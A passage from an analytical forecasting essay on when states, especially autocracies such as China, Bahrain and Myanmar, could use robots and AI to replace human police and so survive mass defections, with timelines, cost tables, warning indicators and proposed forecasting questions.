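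The calculation shows how fast production could grow if machines did all the work, but not whether they will. Binder argues that it would matter little if machines could not do a few tasks. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. In internal security, however, the people doing that one task could decide the outcome of an uprising by refusing to do it.

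### Why a working robot might spread slowly

Lee expects the move from the first humanoid with all the abilities of a person to 100 million or a billion of them to take 10 to 20 years. One reason is repair, since a robot whose elbow motor fails after a week would not be worth using for most jobs. He also expects companies to prefer cheaper specialised robots, with people doing the few tasks those robots cannot. That would slow humanoid production even as automation advanced.

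A police fleet would be much smaller than the numbers Lee is considering. If the total number of robots grew at a steady percentage rate from 10,000 to 100 million in 10 to 20 years, it would reach 3 million after about 6 to 12 years. Cotra thinks that once everyone agreed robots had good enough bodies and output was doubling every year, forecasters should simply extend the trend. Lee agrees that learning curves make manufacturing costs predictable, but thinks reliability is much harder to predict.

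Kapoor and colleagues expect AI's effects to arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. They compare this to medicine, where AI might find drugs faster but clinical trials would still take years. They also ask how institutions could shorten such delays. A police force could test robots partly in simulation, for example, and a dictator could order it to skip trials that protect the public. But he would still need to know that the robots would obey him, and simulated tests might miss a backdoor or a weakness that protesters could exploit.

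### Turning output into coercion

Even a huge robot industry would not automatically serve a ruler. Private companies might own most of the factories, and their robots would be making goods, machines and more robots. A government could buy or seize some of the robots, but it would also need software for police work and control over the AI that ran them, which might refuse unlawful orders.

Binder also expects automation to make rulers less dependent on citizens' taxes, and compares a fully automated country to an oil state whose rulers can ignore the population. That would apply only once machines ran much of the economy, probably years after an automated police fleet became possible.

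In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian governments could fall behind in AI but still be the first to build an automated industry.

### Two illustrative timelines

The dates below are for a large, middle-income state with its own robot industry. They are illustrations, not forecasts. Under ordinary progress, people continue to lead AI research. In the faster case, AI automates that research in 2027 and can do all white-collar work in 2028.

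| Condition | Ordinary progress | AI research automated in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Robots can arrest people who resist | 2037 | 2031 |
| Factories have built a national fleet | 2039 | 2033 |
| The state can afford the fleet | 2035 | 2032 |
| The state has tested the robots and put them into service | 2041 | 2035 |
| Few people can still block their use | 2043 | 2034 |
| **All five conditions hold** | **2043** | **2035** |

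In the ordinary case, robots could make arrests by about 2037, the middle of the range suggested by errors in earlier forecasts. Even if humanoid output grew by only 30% a year after 2033, factories would make about 7 million humanoids in 2037, so a state that took half of the output would have enough within two years. With the starting cost of $100,000 and learning rate of 20% used earlier, the price would reach about $20,000 in 2035. The last condition takes longest to meet because the state still depends on mechanics and remote operators.

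In the faster case, AI has three years after 2028 to learn from physical trials and help improve robot hands. Robots become good enough for factories and warehouses first, which creates enough demand for companies to expand production from the end of 2028. If that expansion went about as fast as Denain and Rivière consider possible, output would reach several million robots a year by the end of 2031. AI could replace most remote operators almost at once, and robots with better hands could start to repair one another.

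Two delays are the same in both cases. Factories need two years to build the fleet after a suitable robot exists. Testing the robots, changing the rules and reorganising the security forces takes four years because these steps depend on people, some of whom will resist. A ruler in a hurry could shorten the second delay, but in the faster case that would bring the final date forward by only one year, to 2034, when few people could still block the robots' use.

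If Lee is right about how slowly robots spread, the fleet would take 6 to 12 years to complete instead of two. Even with AI research automated in 2027, it would not be finished until between 2037 and 2043, which would erase much or all of the time saved by faster AI progress.

A deliberate slowdown of AI would delay the faster timeline, though perhaps by less than the length of the slowdown. If governments paused the development of more capable AI for two years before it automated research, robots would be able to make arrests in 2033 instead of 2031. Factories could keep expanding for civilian customers during the pause, and two years of growth at 70% a year would nearly triple their output. The final date would move from 2035 to 2037, or to 2036 if the state used the pause to prepare its police. Limits on selling robots to security forces would act more directly on the slowest step, but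 would need the support of the countries that make the robots.

Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Binder thinks stopping an industrial explosion altogether would be very hard, because any country that allowed it would become much richer than those that refused. His argument is stronger for factories than for robot police, which would give a country no comparable economic advantage.

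### Software could come first

AI could make a ruler less dependent on enforcers before robots can make arrests. In the earlier example of a state with a partly robotic force, mass defection left the state with 20% of its capacity if the robots needed willing operators and 52% if they did not. AI that replaced the operators could raise that capacity from 20% to 52% with one software update and no new robots. In the faster timeline, AI good enough to replace many drone and camera operators might exist by 2028 or 2029.

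AI could also replace analysts, dispatchers and some commanders. Few of them confront crowds, but they can delay orders, leak plans or warn the opposition. Replacing them would remove these ways of refusing to cooperate, a loss that would barely show up in a count of officers on the street.

A ruler could use AI to direct inexperienced loyalists too. Lee thinks AI could run a society through people with cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost, though he doubts that people would put up with it. Suppose a government has 100,000 officers, needs half of them to hold power, and 80,000 refuse to act. If a recruit with AI instructions could do half an officer's work, the government would need 60,000 recruits. The cameras would show who was holding back, and the recruits would have had little time to build the trust that helps soldiers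 mutiny together. But they could still quit, and a ruler whose own police had deserted him might struggle to find 60,000 replacements.

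## Which states could automate first

Some states could replace their enforcers years before others. Five tests help to compare them:

1. **Access:** can the state build or buy capable robots and the AI that runs them?
2. **Money:** how much would a fleet cost relative to national income?
3. **Size:** how many robots would it take to replace the force?
4. **Motive:** does the ruler have reason to distrust human enforcers?
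5. **Freedom from restraint:** could courts, voters or a legislature stop the ruler from using robots on the population?

The table applies these tests to seven states. Bahrain represents the Gulf monarchies, and Myanmar represents poor autocracies that would have to import robots. Each fleet is sized for an uprising, using the same assumptions as before, and each robot costs $50,000.

| State | Robots needed | Cost as share of one year's GDP | Access | Motive | Freedom from restraint |
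|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1.6–5 million | 0.4–1.3% | High | Medium | High |
| Bahrain | 19,000–60,000 | 2–6% | Medium | High | High |
| Singapore | 6,300–20,000 | 0.1–0.2% | Medium | Low | Medium |
| United States | 490,000–1.6 million | 0.1–0.3% | Medium | Low | Low |
| Russia | 780,000–2.5 million | 2–6% | Low | Medium | High |
| Israel | 19,000–60,000 | 0.2–0.6% | Medium | Low | Medium |
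| Myanmar | 100,000–330,000 | 8–25% | Low | High | High |

The figures for Israel and Myanmar assume the worldwide median number of police per person, and Bahrain's use a police count about 20 years old. None of the seven states does well on every test.

### Why capacity and motive point to different states

Under the earlier assumptions about lifetime and maintenance, a robot bought for $50,000 costs about $33,000 a year. That is less than half the annual cost of an officer in a rich state, but more than six times the cost of one in a poor state. Coups and mutinies are much more common in poor countries, so the rulers with the most reason to fear their own forces are often the least able to afford robots to replace them.

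Hill and Gerras (2024), two professors at the U.S. Army War College, argue that totalitarian rulers would want autonomous forces because their own militaries are a threat to them. Machines would make these rulers less dependent on soldiers who might one day challenge them, and would give the centre more control over operations. Hill and Gerras say Russia and China are also motivated by shrinking working-age populations and fear of falling behind the United States. The article offers no data for any of these claims. It aims to persuade the United States to develop autonomous weapons, which gives Hill and Gerras a reason to stress how badly rivals want them.

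Armed drones offer a partial test, because researchers have recorded which states acquired them and when. In *Who's prone to drone?*, Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2022) found that whether a state was a democracy had no significant effect on its pursuit or acquisition of armed drones from 1994 to 2010. From 2011 to 2019, non-democracies became significantly more likely to pursue and obtain them, which the researchers attribute to China's entry into the export market. DroneXL (2020) reports that only three countries had armed drones before 2011, and that 11 of the 18 that acquired them over the next nine years bought from China. The buyers included Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt.

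So autocrats' motives made little visible difference until someone was willing to sell them drones. The same could happen with police robots, though many of these buyers wanted drones to fight insurgents or gain prestige, not to guard against their own officers. *Droning On*, an earlier study of the spread of drones, found that democracies as well as autocracies were more likely than mixed regimes to develop armed drone programmes.

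### China

Andreas Urbanski, a former Airbus employee, argues in RUSI's *The Next China Shock Will Hit Defence* that China's industry gives it an advantage in automation. Chinese factories installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, nine times as many as American factories did. The parts for a Western robot cost nearly three times as much as those for a Chinese one. Urbanski also thinks China's shrinking population makes combat machines a "demographic necessity".

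Urbanski writes about conventional war, and his argument about industry applies to policing better than his argument about population. China has roughly 750 million workers, and its police and paramilitary forces employ about 0.3% of them. If the workforce shrank by a quarter, forces of the same size would need about 0.4%. China could recruit that many people, though it might have to pay them more.

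China is also putting robots to work sooner than other countries. Caixin's *China Targets 10,000 Humanoid Robots in Commercial Use by End-2026* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the government told local authorities and state-owned companies to test and adopt robots, aiming to have more than 10,000 humanoids in commercial use by the end of the year. SUPCON, which makes Hangzhou's traffic robots, says that nearly 50 such robots were at work in about eight cities by August 2026 and expects almost 200 by the end of the year, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. OECD's *China Showcases AI-Powered Humanoid Robots for Security and Policing* (2026), an AI-generated summary of news reports, says that Chinese companies showed humanoids for riot control at a Beijing conference in 2026, though an exhibit is little evidence of whether such robots could hold back a crowd.

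Cheung (2025), in *Sunny Cheung Testimony*, told a commission of the U.S. Congress that China still relied on foreign suppliers for the advanced AI chips, torque sensors and harmonic drives (a type of precision gear) that its robots need. China is working hard to make these parts at home, and it already depends on foreign suppliers for less than any other state on the list does.

The evidence about motive is harder to interpret. *The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think* (Lin, Hart and colleagues, 2026) counts 36 generals and lieutenant generals whom Xi Jinping has officially purged since 2022, and another 65 who are missing or may have been purged. Of the 47 officers who were full generals in 2022 or later, 41 are in one of these groups. The purges have also reached the People's Armed Police, which would handle a large riot. An essay in *War on the Rocks* argues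 that the purges and the army's rapid adoption of AI have a common cause, because Xi distrusts his commanders and hopes machines can make up for them.

That reading is plausible but goes beyond the evidence. Corruption explains some of the purges, and armies whose leaders trust their generals are adopting AI just as eagerly. *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, by the American research organisation CNA, found that most Chinese military writers expect humans to stay in command of autonomous systems. But these writers would allow people only limited control at the tactical level, which is where a line of riot police works.

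China has only a medium motive to automate internal security, because its human forces have not failed the party since it took power. Xi Jinping does have reason to worry about commanders refusing orders. In 1989 Xu Qinxian, who commanded an army near Beijing, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Tiananmen Square, but the government imprisoned him and crushed the protests with other units.

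### Whether autocracies have an industrial advantage

In their Forethought podcast, Davidson and MacAskill also discuss why authoritarian regimes might have a structural advantage once robots can build robots.

Binder's growth calculation suggests one possible reason. In it, ordinary consumption lengthened an automated economy's doubling time from 14 months to 26, so the economy would grow faster under a government that could hold down consumption without losing an election. Such a government could also override objections to new mines, power lines and factories.

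Asialink's *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution* argues the opposite, on the grounds that every industrial revolution so far began under "advanced democratic capitalism". This stretches the word "democratic", because few men and no women could vote when Britain industrialised. Autocracy also does not rule out innovation today. *How China achieved innovation without freedom* (Lind, 2025) points out that China has joined the world's ten most innovative economies by combining political control with selective economic openness.

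This debate matters less for internal security than it seems to. Even China's largest fleet would be tiny compared with the output of an economy in which robots build robots. An industrial advantage would help China become the main supplier to other autocracies, but it would have little effect on which state replaced its enforcers first.

### The Gulf monarchies and Singapore

Bahrain has a stronger motive to automate than China. Its Sunni monarchy rules a mostly Shia population and has long recruited police from Pakistan and other countries, partly because foreigners are less likely to sympathise with protesters. During the mass protests of 2011, Saudi troops and Emirati police entered Bahrain to support the government. Robots would be another outside force, and a richer neighbour could lend or pay for them. Kuwait and Qatar have had less unrest, so Bahrain's rating does not apply to the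 whole region.

No Gulf state makes humanoids in large numbers, but Chinese companies are interested in selling robots there. AiMOGA, a robot company backed by the Chinese carmaker Chery, sees a market for police robots in the Middle East, where officers work in extreme heat. According to Zhang, DEEP Robotics says the humanoid it sent to the Hangzhou Marathon can operate at up to 55°C. At a Riyadh arms fair in February 2026, a Chinese state-linked firm presented a robot dog carrying four anti-tank missiles. Urbanski says the firm built it for export. The robot dog would be useless for making arrests, but its appearance in Riyadh shows that Chinese firms are willing to sell armed ground robots to the region.

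Singapore has more money than Bahrain and needs even fewer robots. Lind calls it "high-tech, authoritarian", though it holds elections and its courts handle ordinary cases reliably, so its freedom from restraint is medium. But the government has no reason to fear its police. The same party has governed since 1959 without a serious mutiny, and the police include a contingent of Gurkhas from Nepal, which the British created in 1949 as a force outside the colony's ethnic divisions. The state wants robots because it is short of workers, so it could have a high ratio of robots to officers without ever planning to use them against a crowd.

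### The United States and Israel

The United States leads in AI but makes few robots. By Urbanski's count, American manufacturers sold fewer than 500 humanoids in 2025. The country also has about 18,000 separate police agencies, most of them under local control, so a president could not automate them with one order. In November 2022, San Francisco's legislators voted to let police kill with remotely controlled robots in emergencies, but they reversed the decision a week later after protests.

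These restraints apply mainly to local police, not to the kind of robot army that Forethought warns about, which obeys a single person. The low rating for the United States would rise quickly if a president could send such an army into cities and the courts or Congress failed to stop it.

Israel has gone further than most states in placing remotely controlled weapons where they can be used on crowds. In 2022 its army installed gun turrets at a Palestinian refugee camp in the occupied West Bank that can fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets. Because soldiers operate them, the turrets add nothing to the machine share. Palestinians there cannot vote in Israeli elections, which weakens one restraint on the turrets' use, but a government that used such weapons on Israeli citizens would face voters and courts. In 2023 thousands of reservists put pressure on the government by threatening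 to stop serving over a plan to weaken the courts, but the government did not depend on those reservists to control crowds.

Democracies adopt technology that could support authoritarian rule. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six AI systems: American licence-plate cameras, British facial-recognition vans, an Amsterdam welfare-fraud detector, Israel's Lavender, a policing platform in the Chinese region of Xinjiang, and facial recognition in the Moscow metro. Under every type of government they studied, they found features that enable authoritarian practices, such as weak oversight and police access to data that other agencies had collected for other purposes. They had expected these features to differ between types of government.

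The six systems can't be used to estimate how common the problem is, because the researchers chose them partly for the information available in English. The researchers also looked for features that enable abuse and left those that prevent it for later work. Only Amsterdam formally dismantled its system, after audits found bias. Democratic restraint may therefore be better at making a government give up such a tool than at stopping it from adopting one. Five of the systems only watch or flag people, and the sixth, Lavender, picks targets for others to strike, so none is evidence of how voters would react to robots that use force on citizens.

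### Russia

The Moscow metro's facial recognition system began as a way to pay fares. It automated surveillance, but officers still made the arrests. By 2022 it had led to the detention of 141 residents over protests, and police had arrested some past protesters before major holidays, when no protest had begun.

Russia's leaders have recent reasons to worry about the loyalty of armed men. In June 2023 the Wagner mercenary group seized a military headquarters in the southern city of Rostov and drove most of the way to Moscow, and few regular units tried to stop it. The government responded by arming people it trusted more. Within days the head of the National Guard announced that his force would receive heavy weapons.

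Russia builds huge numbers of drones, but it needs Chinese components to make them and has no large humanoid industry. The war in Ukraine also uses up most of Russia's drones. Russia could probably use fewer people for killing and surveillance long before it could replace its riot police.

### Myanmar and other poor importers

Thousands of soldiers and police have deserted since Myanmar's military took power in 2021, and in 2024 the junta began enforcing conscription. Few governments have a stronger motive to automate, but even by the low estimate, a fleet would cost about 8% of a year's GDP.

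Poor governments can still import drones. *China's Drone Diplomacy* describes China as a "supplier of last resort" for militaries in Asia, the Middle East and Africa. Penn Global's *Combat Drones Made in China Are Coming to a Conflict Near You* reports that Russia agreed in January 2021 to supply Myanmar. It puts China's deliveries at only 220 drones to 16 countries over a decade. A trade in police robots would have to be hundreds of times larger than that to automate internal security in even one medium-sized state.

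A state's opponents can buy drones too. Schwartz, Chin and Bartos report that 40 states used drones in 2023, up from 16 in 2018, and that 91 non-state groups had carried out drone attacks. Myanmar's rebels captured many army positions in late 2023 with the help of cheap commercial drones. Rebels would have more trouble obtaining humanoids and armoured ground robots, because these cost more and come from fewer factories.

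### What could hold rulers back

Loyal human forces are cheap and have recently been enough to keep governments in power. Iran's government survived in January 2026 without robots, and Belarus's survived the largest protests in its history in 2020 because its riot police kept obeying orders. Chatham House's *China's 'smart authoritarianism' has upended ideas about autocracies' limitations* (2025) describes how China also relies on semi-private enforcers to intimidate people, which lets the party keep its distance from the violence.

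Better conventional weapons can also reduce the number of loyal people a ruler needs. Research by Jacob Hariri and Asger Wingender, summarised by ScienceBlog, found that countries are less likely to become democracies when their regimes have modern weapons. A ruler whose well-armed guards have just won has little reason to spend billions on untested robots. A ruler has the strongest reason to buy them after seeing units hesitate but narrowly keeping power and control of the budget.

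Rulers may also distrust machines that foreigners built or update. An importer would rely on its supplier for spare parts, software and replacements. If robots last three years and their ages are evenly spread, an embargo would shrink a fleet of 60,000 to 40,000 after one year and 20,000 after two. China could use its magnet exports to put similar pressure on states that assemble their own robots. Urbanski reports that delayed Chinese shipments nearly stopped production at German car suppliers.

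A state that imports robots may depend less on foreign suppliers for AI than for hardware. China's leading models are open-weight, so anyone can download, modify and run them, and Urbanski notes that they have no built-in government kill switch. The importer could run the robots' high-level AI on its own computers, though the software that controls the motors might still come from the manufacturer. The importer could also store spare robots. Two years of replacements for a fleet of 20,000 would cost about $0.7 billion at $50,000 per robot, which Singapore could afford but Myanmar could not.

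Suspicion of a foreign supplier does not always stop a purchase. In 2018 Le Monde reported that computers in the African Union's Chinese-built headquarters had sent data to Shanghai every night for years. China denied it, and the African Union signed a new agreement with the Chinese technology company Huawei the next year. A robot army is more dangerous than a computer network, but a ruler who feared a coup would have to weigh the risk of relying on a foreign supplier against the risk of relying on his own generals. Some would prefer the supplier, because it would not want to rule the country itself and would have a good reason to keep a paying customer in power.

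Interior ministries are likely to resist layoffs, since their budgets and influence depend on having many staff. But keeping officers employed would not necessarily preserve their leverage. Suppose a government needs half of its existing capacity to hold power. If it keeps every officer and adds robots that can do half the force's work without operators, it can survive even if every officer refuses to work. A ministry might welcome the larger budget and realize too late that the government no longer depended on its officers.

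### The first partial and the first near-total state

Surveillance is already partly automated. China will probably be the first state where robots also do much of the routine patrolling and guarding, because it has the factories, official targets and few legal obstacles. A different government could be the first to use machines to survive a mutiny. A regime with autonomous attack drones might do so without ground robots, if it were willing to kill enough people.

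Near-total automation is more likely to come first in a small, rich autocracy such as a Gulf monarchy. If Bahrain needed half of its security capacity to hold power, 9,500 to 30,000 robots would be enough. That is less than 2% of the high estimate for replacing China's 2.5 million enforcers, and at most 4% of what China would need to replace half of its capacity on optimistic assumptions. A supplier could fill Bahrain's order while most of China's police were still human.

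A small state would have to wait for robots that can make arrests. In the ordinary timeline used earlier, these arrive in 2037, and testing them and reorganising the police takes until 2041. A large state would have to wait until 2043 for its dependence on mechanics and operators to fall far enough. A Gulf monarchy might avoid those two extra years by hiring a few thousand foreign technicians, as it already hires foreign police. In the faster timeline, testing is the last step for both, so both would finish in about 2035, though the small state could finish sooner if it bought a system that another government had already tested on its own streets.

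## Signs that human enforcers are becoming unnecessary

Rulers are unlikely to announce that the police have lost their power to refuse orders, so outsiders have to rely on leading indicators, which are changes that tend to come before that point. A good indicator is visible from outside the state, appears early enough to act on, and is hard to explain in any other way.

Bayes' rule quantifies that last property. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that within five years a state will be able to survive a mutiny by relying on machines. If the forecaster then sees a sign that is three times as likely in a state that will gain this ability as in one that won't, the odds rise to 3 to 9 and the chance to 25%. A robot at a parade is about equally likely in both, so seeing one leaves the chance at about 10%.

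The table groups eight signs by whether they concern what machines can do, what states buy, who may order machines to use force, or how much a state still depends on people. The levels are judgements, set high enough that a trial or publicity event would not reach them. Signs from all four groups in one country would be much stronger evidence than the same number spread across different countries.

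| Group | Sign | Where to look | Level that should bring a forecast forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Machines per operator | Tenders, staffing tables, accident reports | One person supervises 20 ground robots for a month, including during unrest |
| Capability | Robots making physical arrests | Court records, videos, police statistics | 100 arrests in a year without an operator, with failures also on record |
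| Capability | A protest dispersed mainly by machines | Videos, journalists, human rights groups | Machines clear 1,000 unwilling people with no police line behind them |
| Purchase | Bulk orders by interior ministries | Procurement notices, company accounts, customs data | Robots able to use force, equal to 5% of the police, within two years |
| Authority | Power to use force without case-by-case approval | Laws, police rules, approval logs | A rule that permits it, or approvals that take seconds and almost never end in refusal |
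| Authority | Command chains that bypass officers | Decrees, organisation charts, control-room contracts | The ruler's office can direct the fleet without police commanders |
| Dependence | Smaller or worse-paid riot forces with undiminished capacity | Budgets, recruitment notices, wage data | Numbers fall by a fifth in five years and relative pay falls too |
| Dependence | Automated maintenance | Service contracts, job advertisements | One technician keeps 50 robots running for a year |

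### Capability

One person can supervise 20 robots only if each needs less than three minutes of attention an hour. Robots need more help among barricades and smoke, so the relevant ratio is how many robots one person can supervise while a crowd is trying to stop them. Hangzhou's traffic robots move without remote control, but they use no force.

The closest thing so far to a robot arrest took place in California. *Robot Police Officers*, by the security expert Bruce Schneier, quotes an account of a video that the Sacramento County sheriff's office posted in June 2026. A drone flew into a cluttered house, found a suspect hiding in a corner of the garage and used a strong magnet to pull a knife out of the suspect's hand. People piloted the drone throughout, and it could not have held the suspect.

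There is no public record of a robot without an operator arresting someone who resisted. A single case would be weak evidence, because a police force could stage it or publish only its successes. Even after ten successes in ten attempts, the true success rate could be as low as 74% at 95% confidence (0.05^(1/10)). A hundred successes in a hundred attempts would raise that lower bound to 97%.

Police have begun using drones to give crowds orders, but people still enforce them. Paris police planned to use drones with loudspeakers at a protest for the first time on 5 November 2026, according to Govorit Moskva's *Le Parisien* (2026), a Russian radio station's summary of the French newspaper's report. They planned to use the drones to tell demonstrators to leave the Place de la Nation once the march had officially ended, and hoped this would work better than loudspeakers on vehicles. RIA Novosti,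 a Russian state news agency, reported that evening that the drones were in use. On 21 November, after another march ended on the same square, RIA Novosti described police officers pushing the demonstrators back. Bianet's *Turkish police deploy loudspeaker-equipped drones to disperse public drinkers* (2026) reports that Istanbul's police have used similar drones against people drinking in public.

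The most convincing of the eight signs would be the use of drones to disperse a large crowd of people who want to stay and know that no officers are coming. Without that knowledge, people may leave because they expect officers to follow the drones. This sign would come late, however, perhaps only when a government was already close to being able to survive without its police.

### Purchases

Interior ministries are far below the 5% level, which would mean 125,000 robots for China's police and paramilitary forces and 500 for Singapore's police. Landes reports in *China's Robot Cop Hits The Streets* that AiMOGA, whose robots direct traffic in the Chinese city of Wuhu, has delivered 300 humanoids to more than 30 countries. That averages fewer than ten per country, including those delivered to customers other than police.

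The warning level counts only robots able to use force. Singapore's S$100 million programme could pay for 500 robots at US$50,000 each, so a count of all robots could reach that level because of machines that restock ambulances. Company accounts are a useful check on secretive ministries. A listed manufacturer has to report its sales, and an order for tens of thousands of robots would be hard to hide among them, even if the filing did not name the buyer.

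### Authority

In *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, Guariglia (2026) writes that many lawmakers and residents in the United States are discovering that no law protects them from armed police drones and robots. EFF argues elsewhere that whether police arm their drones currently depends more on the policies of the companies that sell them than on the law. Companies can change those policies quickly. Adam Bry, who runs Skydio, a major supplier of police drones, has called it "ultimately misguided" for companies to ban particular uses, though he was answering a question about the military.

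Some machines that use force on civilians are on their way into service. CBS News' *Schools are testing pepper-spraying, strobe-flashing drones to stop shooters* (2026) reports that schools in three states would have such drones in the new academic year. Both chambers of California's legislature unanimously passed a bill to restrict weaponised robots in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it (Mantell, 2026). His reason was that police sometimes use remotely operated robots to drive armed suspects out of hiding with less-lethal force, according to Putman's *Calif. governor vetoes bill that would prohibit weaponized drones*. Remotely operated robots need a willing operator, so they do not increase the machine share.

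Military rules may change before police rules do. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons and required yearly reviews, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, worried that a new version might speed up fielding, shorten testing or limit commanders' judgement. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that a Senate committee's draft defence bill would write into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The Pentagon says the directive also requires good performance "under realistic conditions". The directive does not govern the police, but if a later version dropped either requirement, police rules could follow.

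Human approval can also become a formality while the rule requiring it stays the same. Vision of Humanity reports that in several recent conflicts AI has cut the time needed to review and authorise a strike from about a day to about 20 seconds. It also reports that analysts in Gaza served mainly as an approval step, not an independent check. For police robots, the relevant figures are how long officers spend on each decision and what share of requests they refuse. An officer who approves 999 of every 1,000 requests adds little restraint, but could still halt the system during an uprising by refusing to work, unless it can continue alone.

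Changes in command are harder to observe. Suppose an order to clear a square passes through five officers, each with an independent 10% chance of refusing. The order gets through 59% of the time (0.9⁵). A direct link from the palace to the robots would raise this to 100% without any new machines. A presidential guard that held the access keys to the interior ministry's robots would be a better example of this change than the American command for autonomous warfare that Vincent describes, which would gather drones under a senior officer instead of removing officers from the chain.

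### Dependence

Many countries will have fewer riot officers in the 2030s because they have fewer young people. Pay can help show whether automation is also reducing the need for officers. A shortage of recruits tends to push wages up, while a government that needs fewer officers can cut both numbers and pay. Budget cuts also reduce both, but they should also leave the force less able to handle several protests at once. If numbers and relative pay fall together and the state still polices as many protests at once, automation is a likely explanation. The officer count has to include auxiliaries, because a switch to cheaper auxiliaries would look similar.

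Rulers might also keep their officers and add robots, in which case staffing and pay would not show whether the officers were still needed. A better sign would then be who maintains the robots, because a strike by technicians could still disable the fleet. People do most robot repairs today, and there is no forecasting question on when that will change. A rough proxy is when general-purpose robots will be able to build a small house on their own, which sixteen forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus put at August 2032 as of 5 December 2026. A robot that could do this could probably also change another robot's battery or leg, though finding an electrical fault takes different skills.

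### False alarms and secret programmes

Robots deployed for show are the most common false sign that human enforcers are becoming unnecessary. In April 2025, Thai police sent a humanoid robot to the Songkran water festival, equipped with facial recognition and software meant to tell water guns from weapons. The Rundown's *The rise of 'robocops'* called it "more like a symbolic gesture than a strategic move." The robot's cameras may have been useful, but fixed cameras could have watched the same crowd.

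A target for robot police can still be repeated after the evidence for it has weakened. *Dubai is introducing robotic policemen, to make up 25% of the force* (Ward, 2017) described a modified reception robot as the first phase of the change. Police1, an American website for police officers, has since repeated the 25% goal as a current plan, but the "robots" that Dubai's force reported in 2026 were office software. The pledge, the reception robot and the software are all part of one publicity campaign, so counting them as three signs would overstate the evidence.

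Secrecy creates the opposite problem. A government could register its robots as army equipment, leave them with state-owned companies until a crisis, or buy remotely controlled machines and make them autonomous with a software update. Even when a machine is in use, observers may not be able to tell whether a person is controlling it. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. military acknowledge using an autonomously operated drone* (2021) notes that it was unclear whether a Turkish-made drone that the United Nations had linked to an autonomous attack in Libya was under manual control during the attack. An administrator later voided the forecasting question, which depended on an official statement.

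The physical traces of a large robot fleet are harder to conceal, because it needs depots with heavy power connections and a steady supply of batteries and joints. Robots that keep working through a communications blackout probably do not need remote operators. Finding no traces should reassure forecasters only a little. If a secret programme had an even chance of leaving visible traces, finding none would lower an initial 10% estimate that one exists only to about 5%. Some rulers may instead exaggerate what their robots can do, because officers who believe that machines can replace them have less reason to risk a mutiny.

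### What forecasting platforms ask

Metaculus has several questions about military robots and autonomous weapons. The dates in the table are those of the latest available readings, some of which are more than a year old.

| What the question asks | Forecast | Forecasters | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will a national military or state-affiliated force deploy at least 5,000 quadrupeds in an active conflict zone before 2031? | 50% | 85 | 5 December 2026 |
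| Will Russian or Ukrainian forces deploy a million ground robots in one calendar year before 2031? | 25% | 53 | 5 December 2026 |
| When will a G20 country field fully autonomous lethal weapons with no human in the loop? | May 2031 (middle half: April 2029 to July 2037) | 17 | November 2025 |
| Will "slaughterbots" kill at least 50 people outside a military conflict by 2035? | 75% | 59 in October 2025 | 2026 |
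| Will the United States sign a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons before 2031? | 5% | 48 | October 2025 |

The quadruped forecast has risen from 40%, when 46 people had answered. The reasons listed on Metaculus include fast-growing production and the tens of thousands of other ground robots already in use. But quadrupeds struggle in mud, and the ones Ukraine tried could not hide from Russian troops. The forecast for a million ground robots has fallen from 30%, when an earlier copy of the Metaculus question showed 22 forecasters. Reaching either number would show that armies can buy and maintain robots in bulk, but not whether each robot needs a driver or whether any can control a crowd.

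Metaculus's question about G20 countries is closer to the issue of consent, but the answer depends heavily on definitions. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* warns that "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning. Russia, a G20 member, has used drones that identify targets without an operator, so the answer could already be yes under a loose definition. The median forecast of 2031 suggests that forecasters had a stricter one in mind. Under either definition, the question is about killing in war, and a state could qualify with one type of missile.

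"Slaughterbots", named after a 2017 film by campaigners, are small drones that find and kill people on their own. Wombat's *Will "slaughterbots" kill at least 50 people outside a military conflict by 2035?* asks about the kind of violence that a ruler might use on protesters. Forecasts have ranged from 68% in an early reading to 80% on Metaculus in October 2025, and *What happens when war gets automated?*, from the donor-advising charity Founders Pledge, reports 75% in 2026. But an attack by terrorists or a drug gang could also resolve the question "yes", and a government could kill 50 people this way and still lose power soon afterwards. Founders Pledge also urges caution about such numbers because it had once cited a forecast of an autonomous assassination by 2025, and that question resolved "no".

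Smaller markets cover narrower events. A copy of a Manifold market from May 2026 gave a 6% chance that a humanoid would kill someone in the war in Ukraine that year. Manifold's *Will we see the first lethal strike by generative AI before 2027?* stood at 11%. It has a useful rule that a strike counts even if a person was monitoring the system, as long as the AI fired before that person stepped in.

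### Two questions that would come closer

None of these questions covers whether a government could survive if its enforcers refused to act. A direct question is hard to write because that ability can't be observed until there is a mutiny. Two questions together could cover the problem, one about the fleet and one about an actual uprising.

*When will a state with at least a million inhabitants first have one autonomous ground robot for every two members of its police and paramilitary forces?* A robot would count only if its rules and software let it block or restrain people without a person approving each use of force, and if one supervisor could oversee at least 20 robots. The fleet must also have made 1,000 arrests in the previous year with no officer at the scene. Office software, reception robots and single-use drones would not count. On the assumptions used earlier, 0.3 to 1 robots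 per enforcer would supply half of a force's capacity in an uprising, and the threshold of 0.5 falls within that range. Three independent judges would decide on the balance of evidence, so that a government could not prevent a "yes" by staying silent.

*If at least half of the security personnel in a capital refuse orders or stay away during mass protests before 2046, will the government still be in power 60 days later, and will machines have done most of the clearing and guarding of contested sites?* The judges would base their answer on a United Nations inquiry or at least two independent investigations. The answer would be "no" if foreign troops or a loyal guard did most of the clearing and guarding. Sixty days is longer than Bangladesh's five-week uprising and leaves time for a strike by technicians to take effect.

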